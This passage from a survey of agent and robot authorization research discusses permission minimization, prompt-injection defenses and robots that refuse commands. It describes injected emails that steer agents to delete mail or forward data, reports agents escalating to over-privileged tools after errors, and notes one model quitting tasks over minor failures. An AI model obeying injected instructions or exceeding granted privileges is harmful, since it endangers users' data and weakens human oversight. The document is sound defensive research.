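on the condition that the bundles it grants cover every call. The cost of a bundle is the number of operations it allows. Zhu and colleagues tested the solver on synthetic requests for ten real applications. When they asked language models to choose the permissions instead, proprietary models found the smallest set in 70–83% of cases and open ones in 20–34%.

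One of their examples shows how this helps against manipulation. A user asks an agent to reply to an email about an event. The agent first requests read-only access. The email contains an instruction to delete it after replying, and the agent adds the deletion to its plan, so it now has to request full access to the mailbox. The user can see that a simple reply doesn't need full access and refuse the request.

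An injected instruction that needs no new permission, such as the copy to Bob under a general permission to send mail, triggers no such warning. Zhu and colleagues say they don't guarantee protection against changes within an approved bundle. MiniScope also takes the plan as given. If the agent submits the outside-service plan for the report, the solver will find the smallest set of permissions for that plan, including permission to upload. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the solver's answer is unique. Two sets could allow the same number of operations but expose quite different things.

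Prudentia influences which plan the agent chooses. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, built it on FIDES, an earlier system that labels data as trusted or untrusted. FIDES keeps untrusted text in variables that the planner can't read unless it opens them. If it opens one, software treats its later decisions as untrusted too, and many consequential actions will then need a person's approval. FIDES doesn't give the planner these rules in advance, so the planner encounters them only when a call fails.

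Prudentia's planner can see which rules apply to which tools. Before it opens a variable, it has to justify doing so and list the calls it expects to make next. It can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of text. If a harmless email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can vouch for the email once instead of approving ten actions. (If the email isn't harmless and the user vouches for it anyway, the attacker gets the same convenience.)

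Kolluri and colleagues ran both systems on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in banking, messaging, travel and office work. These are the shares of tasks that OpenAI's o3-mini model finished without any human approval:

| Agent | Finished with no approvals |
|---|---|
| No labels, so every consequential action needs approval | 24.3% |
| Labels and rules, but untrusted text in full view | 35.5% |
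| FIDES, with untrusted text hidden | 50.1% |
| Prudentia, which also shows the planner the rules | 59.1% |

With another model, o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 against 36.8 across the whole set) and finished slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). Both enforce the same policies, so the improvement comes from how the agent plans and asks for help. But Prudentia also added the vouching option and the planning tool, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the rules. No people took part in the test. The researchers counted the points where a person would have had to approve something and assumed approval each time.

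Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, go a step further and propose putting a price on authority. An agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can lease more from a budget, within limits set by its owner. A separate component issues the leases and enforces the limits, whatever the planner does. The cost per minute is

ρ = *s* · Σ *h* · *w*,

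where the sum runs over the extra permissions the agent holds. The weight *w* is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor *h* rises when the agent makes repeated requests. The multiplier *s* depends on how close the session is to a forbidden combination, such as untrusted input, sensitive data and an outward channel all together. It is 1.5 when the session has involved one of these and 3 when it has involved two. The issuer refuses the third at any price.

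In the worked example, an agent has to fix a failing build in a public code repository. Anyone can post issues there, so the session already involves untrusted input. Reading the code adds 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute to the agent's total. Write access adds an outward channel, so reading and writing together add (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. If the agent reads for six minutes to find the fault and then holds both permissions for six more, its total is 93 units, including a small amount added for the second request. If it takes both permissions for 20 minutes at the start, its total is 240.

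A planner that tries to conserve its budget therefore has a reason to gather information before it requests write access. These figures come from an illustrative simulation with hand-picked settings. Whether real planners respond to such prices is an empirical question, as Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge.

### Choosing the more powerful tool

Parkinson and colleagues motivate their proposal with the finding that 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases when a less privileged one would have worked. The finding comes from *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a benchmark of 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario gives the agent a task and six tools that could each complete it, three with ordinary privileges and three with more than the task needs. In one, the agent has to change an employee's manager and can either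 use the normal HR tools or write directly to the employee database, skipping the validation.

To test how agents respond to failures, the researchers made the weaker tools return temporary errors unrelated to permissions. They counted a scenario against the agent if, within five turns, it used a stronger tool while a weaker one remained untried.

The small open model Qwen3-8B picked a stronger tool in 64.9% of scenarios, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 all stayed below 10%. GPT-5.2 picked one straight away in only 5 scenarios, but in 13 after one weaker tool had failed and in 35 after two had failed. Training models to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably lower the rate, which fell slightly in one model and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in another.

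The agents were allowed to use all six tools, so none of this is overreach in the strict sense, and an action check would have passed every call. The principal can prevent such choices by granting access to fewer tools, but only if someone knows in advance which tools the task needs. Otherwise the planner decides which ones to use.

The scenarios are also simpler than real ones. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* notes that the reviewers removed cases where it was unclear which tool had more privilege. The benchmark didn't test explicit refusals, and an agent that gives up on a less privileged tool after a connection error may react quite differently to a refusal.

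Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, used the same scenarios to test whether planners respond to visible prices. They added a note to each tool's description with its type of privilege and a cost from 1 to 10. They also tried an instruction to prefer the least privilege, and the notes and instruction together. Nothing enforced any of this. The results for the large open model Qwen3.5-397B were:

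| What the model received | Used a stronger tool too early | Used a stronger tool at any point | Finished without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Privilege notes | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The notes halved the benchmark's own measure but barely changed whether the model ended up using a stronger tool. They mostly delayed the switch. In one scenario, the model had to publish an article. Without notes, it tried one weaker tool, got an error and escalated to a stronger one. With notes, it tried all three weaker tools, got an error from each and then escalated to the same stronger tool. With both the notes and the instruction, it retried the first tool, which worked.

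The original benchmark makes agents look more restrained than they are because it doesn't count an agent that tries each weaker tool once and then switches to a stronger one, even though a second attempt would have succeeded. Kimi K2.5, with no additions, scored 18.0% on the benchmark's measure but used a stronger tool at some point in 87.3% of scenarios.

The content of the notes mattered, because notes about response times in the same format didn't lower premature escalation in any of the eight models. So planners do use information about privilege, but they seem to need a stated reason to. Restraint can also leave work unfinished. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely touched a stronger tool, but with nothing added it finished only 19.9% of the tasks, because it usually tried each weaker tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. The study didn't include an enforced budget, so that part of the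 elastic proposal remains untested.

### Authorizing the exploration first

Zhou and Zhang suggest what they call staged authorization, in which the principal first authorizes a limited exploration and treats any wider access as a separate request. It relies on the fact that choosing a plan may take less access than carrying it out.

For the report, the first stage might let the assistant see a list of the approved records and their formats, a description of the in-house analysis tool, and Alice's directory entry. This could be enough to tell whether the in-house tool can do the job. If it can, the assistant opens the records and continues under the existing grant. If not, it asks for permission to upload particular records to a particular service, and it can explain what the in-house tool lacks. That request is much easier to judge than one made before the work begins for general access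 to outside services.

The objection that exploration already exposes information is correct for the open web. *AgentTell* and *MosaicLeaks* showed agents revealing private facts through the pages they opened or the searches they made. A first stage that allows free browsing reveals much of what the second stage is supposed to protect, so it should use internal sources as far as possible.

Internal exploration also exposes information, though at first only to the agent. The principal can withdraw read access after the first stage, but Parkinson and colleagues write in their elastic proposal that "information read into a context outlives the authority that reads it". They propose that the issuer keep a record of what kinds of material a session has accessed, even after the permission ends.

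The drawback of this remedy is that what an agent reads in the first stage can limit what it may do in the second. Suppose that in the report task, the assistant reads both the confidential records and the outside document with the line about Bob while exploring. The session now involves sensitive data and untrusted input. An email to Alice would add an outward channel, so the issuer refuses it, even though the task was to send her the report. To finish, the assistant needs either a one-time exception from the owner or a trusted process that cleans the material and hands it to a fresh session. If the assistant had not read the outside document, the issuer would have allowed the email at a higher price.

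Exploration also gives strangers a chance to influence the agent's request for more access. An agent that has read a hostile document may ask for exactly the permission the attacker wants and give a persuasive explanation. Parkinson and colleagues suggest that the issuer ignore the agent's account and write the explanation for the owner from its own records. With Prudentia's hidden variables, the planner can often arrange the work without reading the untrusted text. Some systems go further and fix the agent's limits before it reads any outside data.

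With these restrictions, staged authorization exposes less than letting an agent explore with its full grant and checking only when it acts. How much less is unknown, since Zhou and Zhang present it as a direction for research and haven't tested it. It also can't help when the first look reveals the secret. If a record is titled "Planned layoffs", just listing the files discloses the plan to the assistant, and only a check before the exploration could have prevented that.

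## Robots that weigh a command before answering or only before moving

A robot that takes spoken commands commits itself first when it answers and again when it moves. If it says "okay" and then stops short, nobody gets hurt, but its answer has misled the person who gave the command about what it will do. So its designers have to decide which checks the robot should run before it answers and which can wait until just before it moves.

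The evidence comes from prototypes and from surveys in which people read about a robot or watched one on video. Researchers can trace which component stopped a prototype and what information it had at the time. The surveys measure how a robot's words affect the people who hear them, and a check that runs only before the robot moves comes too late to change those words.

### Five conditions for accepting a command

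Most robots that could refuse a command did so because they didn't know how to carry it out or weren't able to. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, wanted a robot that could also refuse for social and moral reasons, and explain which reason applied. They list five conditions for accepting a command:

- Knowledge: the robot knows how to do it.
- Capacity: the robot is physically able to do it.
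- Goal priority and timing: the robot can do it right now.
- Social role and obligation: the robot's role obliges it to do this for this person.
- Normative permissibility: doing it would violate no principle.

Only the fourth tests authority, and it applies to the speaker. A person can't delegate authority they don't have, so the robot has to work out whose wishes count and for what.

Write α for the robot, β for the speaker and φ for a goal, such as having moved one meter forward. The robot adopts a goal under the rule

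obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ).

In words, it adopts φ if it has an obligation to do φ and no permission to leave φ undone. The obligation can come from either of two roles:

want(β, φ) ∧ isSuperiorOf(β, α) ∧ ¬isAdminGoal(φ) ⇒ obl(α, φ)

want(β, φ) ∧ role(β, adminOf(α)) ∧ isAdminGoal(φ) ⇒ obl(α, φ)

A supervisor can therefore order anything except a reserved set of goals, and only an administrator can order those. (Under these rules, an administrator who wants ordinary work done has to count as a supervisor too.)

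The prototype's only moral principle is safety. If φ could harm anyone, including the robot, the robot has permission not to do it, and the first rule no longer applies. This permission doesn't depend on the size of the harm or the value of the task.

The running system tests the conditions in a different order from the list. It first checks whether the sentence is a command, then whether it has a script for carrying it out. Next it applies the rules about roles and safety. If the goal passes, the robot submits it to the component that carries out actions and says "okay" only if that component doesn't report a failure.

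A stranger with no authority over the robot can find out what it knows how to do, because the robot refuses commands it doesn't know how to carry out before it checks the speaker's role. This hardly matters for a household robot, but a company's software agent that worked the same way would reveal to anyone who asked which operations it could perform.

### Walking toward an edge

In the demonstration, a person tells a Nao, a small humanoid robot, to sit down and then to stand up, and it does both. The person then says "Walk forward." The robot has a script for walking, the speaker has the right role, and none of the robot's stored facts suggest danger, so the command passes every test so far and the robot submits the goal.

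The walking script checks for hazards with the robot's sonar, which finds no surface ahead. The script reports a failure, and the robot replies that it can't walk forward because there is "no support ahead". It also stores this fact. When the person repeats the command, the safety rule can now use that fact, so the robot rejects the goal without submitting it and replies, "But, it is unsafe."

A check at the action stage caught the danger the first time, and an earlier check caught it the second time. The robot had the safety rule from the start but couldn't detect the danger until it had begun to act. An agent that checks its authority before looking at anything has the same difficulty.

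The second refusal took less work, but it relied on an old reading. If someone had pushed a table up to the edge in the meantime, the robot would presumably have refused anyway, because it uses the sonar only after it submits a goal. A remembered refusal is less dangerous than the remembered permissions that Saltzer and Schroeder warned about, though it can block a command that has since become safe.

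The person then says, "I will catch you." The robot says "Okay", and at the next command it walks forward.

The rule about missing support allows exceptions, and the promise presumably created one. Briggs and Scheutz don't describe any test of whether the promise was credible, such as whether the person was standing close enough to keep it, and they don't explain how long the exception lasts.

If the robot believes such a sentence without checking, anyone whose commands it accepts can get around the safety rule by asserting something the robot can't verify. The role test doesn't help, because it establishes that the speaker may give orders, and such a speaker can still lie or be wrong. The sender of the email telling ChatGPT it had "full authorization" exploited a similar weakness, but had no right to give orders.

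A promise also concerns the future, so the robot can't confirm it when it hears it. The robot could first decide whether the plan is acceptable if the person keeps the promise, then look for the person's hands just before stepping off to check that they are keeping it.

Briggs and Scheutz made other videos, including one in which the robot refuses a command because the speaker lacks the right role. All the videos are demonstrations with commands that the designers chose, and Briggs and Scheutz left systematic testing for later.

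### Questions that imply consent

Robots built in this way handled ambiguous commands with a separate mechanism that ran before any moral tests. *A Bayesian Analysis of Moral Norm Malleability during Clarification Dialogues* (Williams, Jackson and Lockshin, 2018) gives an example in which a person tells a robot to run over Tina. The robot knows two people called Tina, so it asks which one the person means.

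The robot wouldn't run over either of them. But its language component has to identify "Tina" before it can finish interpreting the sentence, and for efficiency it asks which one is meant as soon as it finds two matches. The robot isn't yet considering an action at that point, so its ethical reasoning has nothing to evaluate.

A listener, however, is likely to conclude from the robot's question that it would run over at least one of the Tinas. People generally ask only for information they need, and a robot that would refuse in either case doesn't need to know which Tina the person meant. If the person picks one and the robot refuses, the listener still has some reason to think it would run over the other.

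To test whether people draw this conclusion, Williams and colleagues asked 47 people to imagine a robot in front of two important laboratory computers. The participants then imagined telling it to destroy "the computer" and hearing it ask which one. Before and after this exchange, they rated the permissibility of the act on a scale from 1 to 7. Their average rating of how permissible the robot would consider it rose from 3.1 to 4.6. Their average rating of how permissible it actually was rose from 2.4 to 3.8, still slightly below the midpoint.

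The change might have come from answering the same question twice, so *Robot* (Jackson and Williams, 2018) added a control group who imagined telling the robot to inspect the computer. *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms* (Jackson and Williams, 2019) then replaced the text with videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 meters tall, and changed "destroy" to "knock over".

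All these studies report Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the results are under the researchers' hypothesis than under the alternative. Researchers conventionally treat a Bayes factor above 100 as decisive evidence, but it doesn't measure the size of the effect.

| Study | Participants | Shift in the view people attributed to the robot | Shift in people's own view |
|---|---|---|---|
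| Text, no control group (2018) | 47 | 1,319 | 1,069 |
| Text, with control group (2018) | 60 | 9,397.6 | 106.8 |
| Video, with control group (2019) | 58 | 331.1 | 309.6 |

In the video study, both ratings rose by about one standard deviation more than in the control group, which is a large effect.

The control groups heard a harmless request as well as a harmless question, so the human's request to knock over a computer could itself have caused the shift, as Jackson and Williams acknowledge. It's also unclear what people inferred. Someone who hears a robot with ethical training ask which computer to destroy might reasonably conclude that both are due for disposal. That would change their view of the computers without necessarily changing their moral standards.

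### Simulating every reading before speaking

Jackson and Williams (2020), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, moved the moral reasoning ahead of the question. Their robot starts with a set *I* of possible readings of the command, one for each thing that the ambiguous phrase could refer to. For each reading *i* in *I*, it does the following:

1. It makes a temporary copy of its model of the world.
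2. It looks for a sequence of actions in that copy that would achieve *i* without any forbidden action or state.
3. If it finds one, it adds *i* to a list *A* of acceptable readings. Otherwise it adds *i* to a list of rejected readings and records the reason.

The robot's response depends on how many readings are in *A*. In the worked example, the robot can see two notebooks, a plastic vase and a fragile vase. It is not allowed to destroy anything or to fetch the fragile vase.

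| Command | Acceptable readings | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Get the notebook | Two | Asks which notebook |
| Get the vase | One | States that it assumes the plastic vase, explains why it can't get the other, and starts |
| Destroy the notebook | None | Refuses for each notebook and gives the reason |

The robot never asks about a reading that it would refuse, so its questions no longer imply a willingness to do something forbidden.

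This is an early check for the person giving the command, because it finishes before the robot says anything, but it is also a plan check, because the robot has to work out how it would carry out each interpretation of the command. Planning lets the robot find problems that don't appear in the command, such as a harmless request that it can fulfil only by passing through a forbidden state. But the robot also plans for commands that it then refuses.

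Even after the simulation, the robot still checks its actions as it carries them out, and it stops partway through if it runs into a forbidden state that it didn't foresee. A software agent may find it harder to keep its planning harmless. Pepper can consider fetching a vase without touching it, but a software agent may have to search the web to find out how to do a job.

The number of simulations can grow quickly. If "Take the thing to the place" could refer to any of 30 objects and 10 rooms, the robot has 300 readings to simulate. Jackson and Williams suggest simulating only a few likely readings and offering those as options, or asking what "the thing" and "the place" mean without simulating anything.

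The riskiest case is a command with only one acceptable reading, because the robot assumes the person meant that one and starts work. If there is a third vase that it can't see, it may bring the wrong one. Jackson and Williams accept this because the action is still permissible, and they recommend asking for confirmation where a mistake would be serious. An office assistant would often be in that position. Suppose its principal tells it to send a report to Alex, and its authority covers only one of five people with that name. Sending the report to that Alex wouldn't exceed its authority, but the principal could easily have meant another.

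### The cash-box experiment

Jackson and Williams tested their method by showing one of two videos to each of 80 people recruited online. In both, a man arrives at an office and Pepper tells him that nobody else is in yet. He decides he deserves a bonus and asks the robot to steal the cash box. In the first video, Pepper asks whether he means the green box or the red one, as the older system would. In the second, it explains that it can't steal either box because stealing is forbidden.

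The experimenters had four hypotheses about the people who saw the refusal:

| Hypothesis | Bayes factor |
|---|---|
| They would rate the robot as more intelligent | 797.6 |
| They would rate the theft as less permissible themselves | 18.7 |
| They would expect the robot to treat the theft as less permissible | 12,924.4 |
| They would find the robot's response more appropriate | 7,691.4 |

The human's request was the same in both videos, so it can't explain the differences, which closes the gap in the earlier studies. The evidence that the refusal changed what people expected of the robot is overwhelming, but the evidence that it changed their own view of the theft is much weaker. This second effect could have occurred because the question made stealing seem more acceptable or because the refusal reminded people that it's wrong. The experiment can't separate these explanations because nobody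 rated the theft before watching.

The study also can't isolate the effect of checking earlier, because the wording changed along with the order. One group heard a neutral question, and the other heard an explicit statement that stealing is forbidden. Some change in wording is unavoidable, since viewers can't see the order of a robot's internal checks, but a third group could have heard Pepper ask, "Do you really want me to steal a cash box?"

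*Tact in Noncompliance* (Jackson, Wen and Williams, 2019) found that the wording of a robot's response to a request affected how harsh, polite, direct and likeable people found the robot, but not how permissible they found the request. Its 58 participants watched a robot respond to a student who wanted it to look for money in someone else's wallet, or to give a hint in a game. The robot either asked whether the student should be making such a request or rebuked the student outright. Wording could therefore account for part of the difference in appropriateness in the cash-box experiment. The result is harder to apply to the permissibility ratings, because both responses to the student expressed disapproval and Pepper's neutral question didn't.

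The cash-box video didn't test the planning part of the method either. The human used the word "steal", so a list of forbidden verbs could have triggered the refusal. If he had said "bring me the cash box", as a real thief might, the robot would have needed information about whose box it was and whether he was allowed to have it.

The experiment was also limited to one scripted scene. Participants watched it rather than giving commands themselves, because the researchers couldn't ethically make them ask a robot to do something they believed was immoral. The first video ends with the question, so nobody saw the older system refuse after hearing the answer, which might have repaired some of the damage. The same effect might occur with a language model that asks the user before acting, but these experiments only involved robots.

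### A check just before firing

The ethical governor, which Ronald Arkin's group at Georgia Tech designed for armed drones, instead makes its check after planning. It sits between the component that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out. It is named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits.

Each time the drone proposes to use lethal force, the governor turns the latest sensor data into statements such as "the target is inside the permitted zone". It first checks that the attack would not violate any prohibition in the laws of war or the mission's orders, then that at least one order requires the attack rather than merely permitting it. Finally, it looks for a weapon and a release position that keep the expected harm to civilians within a limit that depends on the target's importance. If any test fails, the governor blocks the attack. When a rule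 is the obstacle, it also reports which one to the planning component, which can look for another approach.

In one simulation, a drone finds enemy fighters at a funeral in a cemetery inside the permitted zone. The drone's controller proposes an attack, and the governor blocks it under a rule that protects cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy is close to a hospital and an apartment building. The governor finds a weapon release position that spares both buildings, though the strike could still kill people in a nearby taxi.

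The governor runs once the drone has an actual target, so it doesn't have to predict where the drone will be or whom it will find there. It reassesses the evidence every time the controller proposes an attack. But the controller in these simulations was set to attack any enemy it identified, so every forbidden attack reached the governor, and nothing else would have stopped the drone if the governor had made a mistake. The governor also relies on the sensors to identify targets correctly, which the designers assume will eventually be possible.

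*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a companion program to the governor that checks the operator's authority before the mission. The program sends the operator's name, military ID and training date to a server to be verified. The operator then chooses from missions that a commander has already approved and accepts each order to use force individually. The program also shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. The operator types their name to accept responsibility, and the program passes the rules on to the governor. The early check establishes who is responsible and which rules apply, and the governor applies those rules to a particular target before the robot acts.

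Overriding a prohibition is much harder here than saying "I will catch you". It takes at least two validated messages, in the right order, from two different authorized people. The operator must also read and check off an explanation of each rule the attack would break, and the system reports the override to higher authorities. Stopping an attack takes one person and no explanation. Arkin and colleagues add that it may be wise not to allow prohibitions to be overridden at all.

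With two messages, a single liar or mistake isn't enough, and investigators know whom to ask afterwards, but the operators' description of the facts could still be wrong.

The evidence for the companion program is thin. An experimenter played a new user in two scenarios and confirmed that the program displayed the relevant rules. The test doesn't show whether real operators would read the rules before clicking through them or make better decisions.

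### Which reason the robot gives

The order of the checks also determines which explanation people hear. If a robot stops at the first failed check, and it checks its abilities first, it will refuse an immoral request by saying that its arms are too weak. This suggests that it would have agreed if it were stronger.

Hanson, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, asked 97 people which reasons they would want to hear. In their videos, someone tells a Nao to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping woman. The cup is empty, full of water or full of hot coffee, so the requests vary both in how wrong they are and in how hard they are for the robot. Each person saw three of the nine requests and chose among four refusals each time:

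| Reason in the refusal | Times chosen |
|---|---|
| The act is wrong | 132 |
| The act is wrong, and the robot would probably fail | 126 |
| The robot would probably fail | 13 |
| No reason | 20 |

People wanted the moral reason in 258 of 291 choices, and this preference barely changed with how severe or difficult the request was. They split almost evenly on whether to include the practical reason too. Some thought it weakened the moral point, and others thought it would discourage the person from asking again.

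The participants already knew what the robot could and couldn't do, which may have made the practical reason seem redundant. They also considered all the requests wrong, even the one with the empty cup, so the results may not apply to milder cases. *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues, 2021) treats when to refuse and how to refuse as separate challenges, but Hanson's results connect them. A robot can give the moral reason only if it has already done the moral reasoning, so it can't stop at the first practical obstacle.

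The same applies to software agents, where reporting the wrong reason for a failure can lead an agent to exceed its authority. Suppose an assistant tries to upload confidential records to an outside service and reports that the file is too large. The user may well compress the file and tell it to try again. If the assistant had checked its authority too, it could have explained that it wasn't allowed to upload the records at any size.

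### Overruling a refusal

*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026), a position paper without experiments, proposes that machines test commands in a fixed order, first for feasibility, then for safety, then for norm violations and finally for efficiency. If the machine stops at the first failure, it will give the kind of refusal that Hanson's participants disliked.

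A more serious problem with the first step is that Slavkovik and colleagues allow for a machine that tests feasibility by attempting the task. If the attempt succeeds, the remaining checks come too late. A machine should test feasibility first only if it can do so without side effects, as in Jackson and Williams's simulations.

They also argue that a machine shouldn't examine every command, because that would be inefficient. It could examine only commands on a fixed list, or only those that cross some threshold, such as interrupting another task or possibly conflicting with a norm. The trigger is then itself a check, and a harmful command that doesn't set it off gets no further scrutiny.

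Their proposal is most detailed on who can overrule a refusal:

| Reason for refusing | Can the user overrule it? |
|---|---|
| The task isn't feasible | No |
| It would endanger the user | Yes |
| It would endanger the surroundings, including other people | No |
| It would damage the machine | In an emergency |
| It would be unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| It would be inefficient | In an emergency |

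To overrule the machine, a user has to show that they have the authority and accept liability for the result. If the machine objects on moral or legal grounds, they also have to argue the point with it. By this standard, "I will catch you" shouldn't have been enough to make the Nao walk forward. The danger was to the robot, there was no emergency, and the speaker didn't offer to pay for any damage.

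The paper's treatment of other people is harder to defend. Users can't overrule a refusal that protects bystanders, because bystanders haven't agreed to the risk. But users can overrule a moral objection, and one of the paper's examples is a machine that refuses to send phishing emails, even though the recipients haven't agreed to the risk either.

Accepting liability doesn't give a user authority over other people's property. Even if the man in Pepper's office had promised to take all the blame, the cash box would still have belonged to someone else.

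## Security tests of agents whose limits are fixed before they read outside data

The Nao robot walked towards the edge because someone talked it out of its safety rule. A software agent has the same weakness if text it reads partway through a task can change what it is allowed to do. One remedy is to set the agent's limits when it has seen only the user's request, and to prevent anything it reads later from changing them.

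Suppose software computes an agent's limits only from the request and other information the designers trust, and blocks any action outside those limits. An attacker who controls the outside data can then influence which permitted action the agent takes, but can't expand the set of permitted actions, even by taking over the agent's reasoning completely. This protection fails if the attacker can insert text into the request or the trusted information, or if the agent can bypass the check. Permitted actions can still be harmful, especially if the software derived the wrong limits from the request.

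Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, compare setting an agent's limits before it reads outside data with an older practice in software. A program can work out from its command-line arguments which privileges it needs, drop the rest, and only then process untrusted input such as network packets. An attacker who takes over the program with a malicious packet can't use the dropped privileges. The comparison is weaker for requests such as "send the report to our partner", which need interpretation, whereas a command-line argument usually names a file exactly. Most of these designs therefore use a language model to set the limits. Tiffany and colleagues argue that this model is safer than the agent because it receives no outside text and has one narrow task.

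All the designs in this section set the limits before the agent reads outside data, then check each tool call against them before carrying it out. Surapani and colleagues argue for authorizing each action separately instead of extending broad trust at the start, and these designs largely do so.

### Fixing the plan or only the permissions

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads outside data. A planning model that never receives this data turns the user's request into a program in a subset of Python. A special interpreter runs the program, tracks which values came from untrusted sources, and checks each tool call against a policy. A second model, which has no tools, handles any text that needs reading. Kolluri and colleagues group CaMeL with FIDES because both keep untrusted text away from the planner.

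For the report task, the program would open the approved records, have the second model summarize them, and then look up Alice and send her the summary. Even if the second model reads the line about Bob, it can't call the mail tool, and the program has no step that sends anything to Bob.

Conseca fixes only the permissions. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, describe how it works:

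1. The developer chooses which information to trust. In the prototype this included user names, email addresses, the date and the names of files.
2. A language model receives the request, the trusted information and the tools' documentation, and writes a policy. For each tool, the policy states whether the agent may use it, with what arguments, and why.
3. The agent plans as usual, and may read untrusted text along the way.
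4. Before each tool call, ordinary software compares the call with the policy. If it refuses the call, it gives the agent the reason, so that the agent can try something else.

In one example, Alice asks the agent to answer any urgent work emails. The policy lets it send email from her account to addresses at her company if the subject contains "urgent", and forbids it from deleting anything. A hostile email might persuade the agent to try to empty the inbox, but the software would block the call.

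The weak spot in these agents is the information they trust. Tsai and Bagdasarian point out that an email address can be long enough to contain instructions. File names seem risky too, since an outsider can often choose the name of an attachment.

Sapien is in between, because its policies fix the permitted sequences of tool calls. A policy for the report could look like this, where · means "then" and * means "any number of times":

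read_record* · look_up(Alice) → *a* · send(to = *a*)

The software blocks all messages until the agent has looked up Alice, then allows one message to the address the lookup returned. The agent can still choose which records to read. For properties that code can't test, such as whether an email faithfully summarizes a document, a policy can use another language model's answer to a yes-or-no question. Text in the document might cause that model to answer incorrectly, but the rest of the policy still applies.

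In *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) also narrow the list of tools the agent can see. A server turns the user's message into a short-lived certificate, which lists the kinds of action the user asked for and the records and amounts involved. The server then hides the tools the certificate doesn't cover. If the user asks for a summary of this month's records, the agent never sees the export tool. If the user asks to delete record 123, the agent sees the delete tool, but the server blocks it from deleting record 124. The certificate can only reduce the permissions the organization has already given the agent.

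| Design | Fixed before the agent reads outside data | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | The program of steps | The data that the steps handle |
| Sapien | The permitted sequences of calls | Which permitted sequence to follow |
| Conseca | The permitted tools and arguments | The plan |
| Zhu and Wang's certificates | The visible tools, with limits on records and effects | The plan |

When only the permissions are fixed, a hostile document can still change the plan, so the agent may waste time or leave the job unfinished. Tiffany and colleagues say that Sapien doesn't protect against text that persuades an agent to give up.

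### What the tests found

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 tasks involving files and email, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the agent's model. The agent finished an average of 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.2 under a fixed policy that forbade only deletion, none under one that forbade all changes, and 12.0 with Conseca. The researchers also planted an email from an employee asking the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort emails. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except the one in which the user had told the agent to carry out any request in urgent emails. The test used only one planted email, so it is more a demonstration than a measurement of how often attacks succeed.

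Sapien's tests are newer and much larger. Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent and asked whether the policy would allow any sequence of calls that achieved the attacker's goal. By this standard, an agent with no policy always fails. They used the 97 tasks in AgentDojo and 108 longer ones in Toolathlon, a benchmark with 32 applications and more than 600 tools. For comparison, they had a language model write a plain list of permitted tools for each task.

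| Test | Attacks blocked by the tool list | Attacks blocked by Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, four models | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, all tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon, 20 tasks, four models | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |

The four models were Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash from Google. Sapien finished one to five fewer of the 97 AgentDojo tasks than an agent with no policy. In the smaller Toolathlon test, it finished 43 of 80 runs, while the agent with no policy finished 45.

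Tiffany and colleagues describe the tool list as Conseca-style, but it contains only tool names, while Conseca's policies also restrict arguments. Conseca itself might therefore have blocked more attacks than the tool list did.

The two benchmarks give such different results because their attackers want different things. Many AgentDojo attacks need a tool that the user's task doesn't, so even a crude limit stops them. The researchers wrote the Toolathlon attacks to use the task's own tools and data. A limit set in advance is much less effective against an attacker who wants the agent to do the permitted task badly.

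Zhu and Wang's results are harder to interpret. They ran three open models (GPT-OSS-120B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-Next-80B) on 34 invented tasks, three times each. In the 198 runs with a hostile or ambiguous task, the system accepted 40 actions that went beyond the request. All 40 remained drafts awaiting review, and the system carried out no unsafe actions.

The certificates may have contributed little to that zero, because they run on top of OpenPort, a gateway that already turns risky changes into drafts. In a separate test with 176 scripted tasks, OpenPort carried out no unsafe actions even without the certificates. The certificates did change how much the agent could see and propose in that test. Every hostile or ambiguous task either left an unjustified high-risk tool visible or got an improper action accepted without them, but none did with certificates that the researchers had written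 themselves.

None of the 108 runs with a harmless task finished without review. In 36 of them, the agent produced a draft for someone to approve. Another 67 failed because the model's tool call was malformed, so those failures are evidence about the models more than about authorization.

Zhu and Wang also tested how much it helps to hide tools. They gave each model 54 hostile tasks, first with the full list of tools and then with the shortened one:

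| Model | Unsafe proposals, all tools visible | Unsafe proposals, some tools hidden |
|---|---|---|
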